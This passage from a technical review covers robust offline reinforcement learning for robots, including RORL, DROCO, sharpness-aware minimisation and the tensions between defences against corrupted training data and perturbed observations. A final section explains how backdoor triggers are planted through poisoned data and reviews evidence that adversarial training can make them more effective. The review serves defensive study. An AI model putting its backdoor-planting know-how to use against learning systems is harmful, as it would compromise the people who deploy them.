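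The table simplifies RORL. RORL's policy maximises the lowest of the ten Q-value estimates, so disagreement among them also penalises logged actions. Training tends to reduce this disagreement, because it fits all ten Q-functions to the same target for those actions.

Adding Robust IQL's Huber loss to RORL would cause another problem for rare samples. Suppose the long step has a value target of 180, the Q-functions around it disagree by 15, and all estimates within the box rise and fall together. With equal weights on the two losses, RORL's penalty pulls the estimate q down with a strength of 2 × 15 = 30. Under squared error, the target pulls q up by 2 × (180 − q), so q settles at 165. Under the Huber loss with κ = 1, the upward pull is at most 1, and q keeps falling until the disagreement drops below 0.5. Limiting the penalty's pull in the same way could avoid this.

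### Flat in the weights or flat in the input

Methods for both threats also favour flat functions. RORL's smoothing makes the output flat in the input, while sharpness-aware minimisation, the optimiser that Xu and Chen added to IQL and Robust IQL, makes the loss L flat in the network's weights θ. It solves

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)].

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as the counterpart of adversarial training, which has the same form but perturbs the input instead of the weights. It also mentions adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method for image classifiers that perturbs both.

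Two policies can be equally flat with respect to their weights but differ tenfold in how much observation errors change their output. For example, suppose two linear policies compute a torque from two readings, s₁ and s₂, one as s₁ + s₂ and the other as 11s₁ − 9s₂. When both readings are 1, both policies output the correct torque of 2. Shifting the weights by a distance of up to ρ changes either output by at most 1.41ρ, because this bound depends on the readings and not on the original weights. But if each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the first policy's torque can change by up to 0.2 and the second's by up to 2.

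In a deeper network the two are connected. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, then

slope in the input ≤ ‖W‖ · (slope in W) / ‖s‖.

If small changes to a network's first-layer weights have little effect on its output, then small changes to its input also have little effect, provided those weights are small. Sharpness-aware minimisation does not directly keep the weights small.

Xu and Chen also varied the rate of corruption in HalfCheetah's states from 0.2 to 0.5 and its scale from 0.25 to 2. The optimiser improved IQL at every level, by 9.3 points at the standard rate and scale and by 1.9 to 5.6 elsewhere. Tuning may have enlarged the gain at the standard level.

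These gains are probably weak evidence of robustness to perturbed observations, because in their main tests Xu and Chen applied the optimiser only to the value function V, which the robot does not use after training. There is some evidence for a broader effect in other settings. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), Lee and Yoon (2025) found that reinforcement learning with a flatter reward produced policies more robust to uncertain actions, states and rewards.

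### DROCO: one method for training and deployment

The closest thing to a joint defence is probably DROCO, the method in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It deals with changes in the dynamics, meaning how the robot's state responds to an action. It trains on a small log from the target robot and a large one from a source, such as an imperfect simulator. The next states in the source log are wrong for the target robot, much like corrupted next states. After deployment, wear on the target robot's parts may change its dynamics again.

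The motivation came from a test of IGDF, an existing method that learns only from the source transitions most similar to the target's. Qiao and colleagues trained it on the full expert log of the ordinary Hopper as target data and a million transitions from a Hopper with restricted joints as source data. When they changed the target robot's joints at deployment, the policy's score fell by 40.9% at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. Less target data made the policy more fragile. A mild change of body shape lowered its score by 21.8% with the full target log and by 66.9% with a tenth of it.

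#### The operator

DROCO uses the ordinary value target for transitions from the target robot. For a source transition, it allows for the worst dynamics near the source's:

r + γ · min over P̂ of E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P̂.

Here V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ that the log supports, and P̂ ranges over all dynamics within Wasserstein distance ε of the source dynamics. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

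Nobody can search over all such dynamics, so Qiao and colleagues rewrite the target as a search over states:

r + γ · E[min over s̄ of V(s̄)], where s̄ lies within ε of the logged s′.

This resembles RORL's search for the worst state in a box, but it perturbs the next state inside the value target instead of the observation that enters the policy.

The Wasserstein distance limits the average shift, while the rewritten form limits every shift, so the two forms are not equivalent, although Qiao and colleagues state that they are. Suppose all states within ε of s′ are worth 100, and a state 5ε away is worth 0. If the dynamics send the robot to that distant state 20% of the time and to s′ otherwise, the average shift is ε and the expected value is 80. The rewritten target is still 100 because it considers only states within ε of s′. It is therefore less pessimistic than the original and does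 not cover rare large shifts.

#### The two guarantees

One proposition concerns training. It assumes that every next state possible on the target robot lies within ε of the source's next state, and that Q changes by at most K per unit of distance. The learned estimate Q̂ then satisfies

Q* − 2γεK / (1 − γ) ≤ Q̂ ≤ Q*,

where Q* is the value of the best policy on the target robot that uses only actions the log supports. DROCO never overestimates, but it may underestimate badly. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the estimate can be up to 198 points too low.

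The other proposition concerns deployment. If the target robot's dynamics change by no more than c, the policy earns at least as much as DROCO estimated. Here c is the largest radius at which the ball around each target next state still fits inside the ball of radius ε around the source's. If the gap between those next states is at most g, this gives

c = ε − g.

The previous example shows that the proof requires every next state to move by at most c, and that a limit on the average movement is not enough.

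In the formula for c, the same radius ε must cover both errors in the log and changes at deployment. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.06 between source and target, only 0.04 is left for wear after deployment. Raising ε to 0.2 increases this to 0.14 but doubles the possible underestimate to 396 points, more than the value of a state worth 300. Qiao and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Once ε covers the gap, raising it further gives more protection at deployment but lowers performance on the unchanged robot.

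#### The practical algorithm

DROCO avoids choosing ε by hand. It trains seven models of the target robot's dynamics, and each predicts a next state for every source transition. The gap between V(s′) and the lowest of the seven predicted values is the penalty u, and the value target becomes

r + γ · [V(s′) − βu].

If V(s′) is 200, the lowest predicted value is 170, the reward is 3 and β is 0.5, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 185 ≈ 186, compared with 201 without the penalty. Setting β to 1 gives the full worst case over the seven predictions. A β of 1 or less worked best on most tasks. The number of models hardly affected the average score, which stayed between 73.2 and 74.7 for three to nine models.

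The rest of DROCO resembles Robust IQL. DROCO defends against bad data with the Huber loss for source transitions and IQL's weighted imitation for the policy, and it combines these two defences with a worst-case search like those in smoothing methods.

#### Results

The table gives average scores on the unchanged target robot. IQL learned from both logs without adjustment, and OTDF is another method that selects source transitions similar to the target's. The first two rows each cover 16 datasets. The remaining rows cover the same eight HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, with and without extra corruption of the source log.

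| Source log | IQL | IGDF | OTDF | DROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints | 57.8 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| Different body shape | 61.4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |
| Eight datasets, no extra corruption | 52.5 | 49.9 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| 30% of states corrupted | 31.8 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| 30% of states corrupted, states normalised | 36.0 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 48.7 |
| 30% of rewards random | 49.9 | 46.5 | 63.9 | 70.9 |

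When Qiao and colleagues corrupt the states in the standard way, DROCO still outscores IQL, but it loses 44% of its score, slightly more than the 39% IQL loses. DROCO's search covers errors in the next state but not in the current state. The random rewards did little harm, but they ranged only from −1 to 1, compared with −30 to 30 in the standard test.

At deployment, Qiao and colleagues restricted joints, altered the body, or moved each next state to a nearby one with a low estimated value. On HalfCheetah with expert data, the strongest version of the last attack lowered DROCO's score by 37.9%, OTDF's by 73.6% and IGDF's by 84.0%. OTDF scored higher than DROCO without the attack, at 79.6 against 67.4, but fell to about 21 under it, while DROCO fell to about 42.

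Replacing the Huber loss with squared error made DROCO less robust to all of these changes. This is direct evidence that a defence against bad data can also help at deployment, at least when the dynamics change. Fixing β at 1 instead of tuning it made the policy slightly more robust but slightly worse on the unchanged robot, as expected from the trade-off.

DROCO might also offer some protection against false readings, although the published tests perturbed only the dynamics at deployment. A policy that avoids states close to dangerous ones has more room for error when a false reading causes a wrong action. But DROCO does not smooth its policy, so a small error in a reading could still change the torques it outputs a lot.

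### Where the defences get in each other's way

The table lists the conflicts by kind of evidence. "Measured" means an experiment showed the effect, "derived" means it follows from the methods' formulas, and "conjectured" means it is only plausible.

| Conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Penalising suspect samples suppresses rare but correct ones that smoothing methods need | Derived |
| The Huber loss cannot hold up a rare sample's value against RORL's penalty | Derived |
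| Stronger pessimism protects at deployment but lowers the score in undisturbed conditions | Measured for changed dynamics |
| A radius wide enough for corrupted states blurs states that need different actions | Derived |
| A corrupted Q-function misdirects the search for the worst perturbation | Derived |
| Removing odd samples thins the data that smoothing needs | Derived; the harm from less data is measured for changed dynamics |
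| Training against perturbed inputs makes backdoors easier to plant | Measured in image classifiers, conjectured for robots |

#### The radius

The radius of 0.07 that Yang, Bai and colleagues used for RORL's policy almost never reaches from a corrupted state back to the true one. To see what a radius of 1 would cost, suppose the correct torque is 2s, where s is a single normalised reading. A policy with torque ks has a mean squared error of (k − 2)², and a false reading within the radius changes its torque by at most kε. Minimising

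(k − 2)² + k²ε²

gives k = 2 / (1 + ε²). At ε = 0.07, k is 1.99, so smoothing costs almost nothing. At ε = 1, k is 1, and the robot responds to every posture with half the torque it needs.

The boxes around different states would also overlap, and a policy that holds its action constant within each of two overlapping boxes must take the same action in both. If states had five independent, normally distributed dimensions, the boxes around two random states would overlap about 3 times in a million at a radius of 0.07 and 42% of the time at a radius of 1.

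Repairing or discounting the corrupted states first would avoid this problem, because the smoothing radius would then only have to cover errors at deployment.

#### The search for the worst perturbation

RORL's Q-function smoothing and ATLA-IQL both use the learned Q-function to choose the perturbed states they train on. If corruption has distorted the Q-function, they may train on harmless perturbations. Suppose shifting any one of Walker2d's 17 readings by ε changes the true value by ε, so the worst false observation within a radius ε lowers it by 17ε. If the Q-function has the wrong sign for the effect of five readings, the search shifts those five in the direction that raises the true value, and the resulting observation lowers it by only 12ε − 5ε = 7ε. The agent then trains against an attack less than half as strong as the worst one.

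RORL's attack experiments suggest that Q-function quality matters for such searches even when the training data is clean. The conflict should be milder for RORL than for ATLA-IQL, because RORL's policy smoothing does not use the Q-function in its search.

#### Removing odd samples

Corruption defences tend to lose unusual but correct samples, which often lie at the edge of the log, where smoothing most needs data. In the linear theory behind RORL, the uncertainty about a value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples in its feature direction. If a filter removes half the correct recoveries from a log, the uncertainty there and the penalty both rise by 41%.

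The IGDF experiment shows how much a smaller dataset can hurt performance at deployment, but Qiao and colleagues removed data at random. A filter that removed the same number of samples could do more harm if it mostly removed unusual states, or less harm if most of the samples it removed were corrupt. Repairing samples, as ADG does, preserves more of the dataset's coverage than deleting them.

### Does robustness to small perturbations invite backdoors?

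A backdoor attack combines corrupted data with perturbed observations. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training data so that the model learns to associate it with a particular output. After deployment, the attacker adds the trigger to an input to produce that output.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training helps or hurts against backdoor attacks, using MNIST and two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images, all already in the target class, so every label stayed correct. For each method, the table gives the percentage accuracy on images with small adversarial perturbations, then the percentage success rate of the backdoor. The Lipschitz penalty discourages outputs that change quickly with the input.

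| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Lipschitz penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 / 17.2 | 93.4 / 67.2 | 0 / 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 64.1 | 48.9 / 99.9 | 0 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 / 3.9 | 18.4 / 65.4 | not tested |

Adversarial training made the backdoor far more successful on all three datasets. Even with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues explain that an adversarially trained network relies less on faint details and more on conspicuous features. A trigger is a conspicuous feature that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of the paper supports this reading and suggests presenting the result as a difference in which features the networks use rather than as a general trade-off.

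Adversarial training also undermined two methods that try to remove poisoned images before the final training. With 1% of the data poisoned, about nine-tenths of the images they removed were good data, which is the same problem as deleting odd samples from a robot's log. The comparison with ordinary networks is imperfect because those networks faced a cruder attack with false labels, which is easier to detect.

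However, neural cleansing, which repairs the network after training, became more effective. It reconstructs possible triggers and trains the network to ignore them. In an adversarially trained network, it reduced the success rate of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 1.2%. In an ordinary network, which again faced the cruder attack, it reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 39.3%. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with neural cleansing as a quick defence against both attacks.

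Later work on classifiers found that the effect depends on the kind of perturbation and trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports a case in which a backdoor always succeeded after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. In a direct reply to Weng and colleagues, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that larger perturbations did not make backdoors more successful when training distorted the images spatially instead of changing pixel values. A journal article with the same title adds that the usual perturbations protect only against certain trigger patterns. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for patterns that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. One such pattern succeeded 20% of the time in an adversarially trained network, but another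 succeeded 60% of the time in a network trained against stronger perturbations.

Smoothing might make a robot easier to backdoor, but this is a conjecture. In the earlier example of a poisoned ankle reading, the attacker could shift the reading by a full standard deviation instead of 0.02. After deployment, the same shift might make the robot push off with its left leg at the wrong moment. RORL's radius of 0.07 is far too small to cover this shift. By discouraging the policy from using fine differences between postures, smoothing could make the policy rely more on the false ankle reading.

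There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect than in image classifiers. RORL penalises changes in the output, much as the Lipschitz penalty does. The Lipschitz penalty alone made backdoors less successful on MNIST and only slightly more successful on CIFAR-10. A robot's 17 readings also contain far fewer faint details to ignore than a photograph's thousands of pixels. Training RORL at several radii on a log with a planted trigger would show whether backdoors become more successful as the radius grows.
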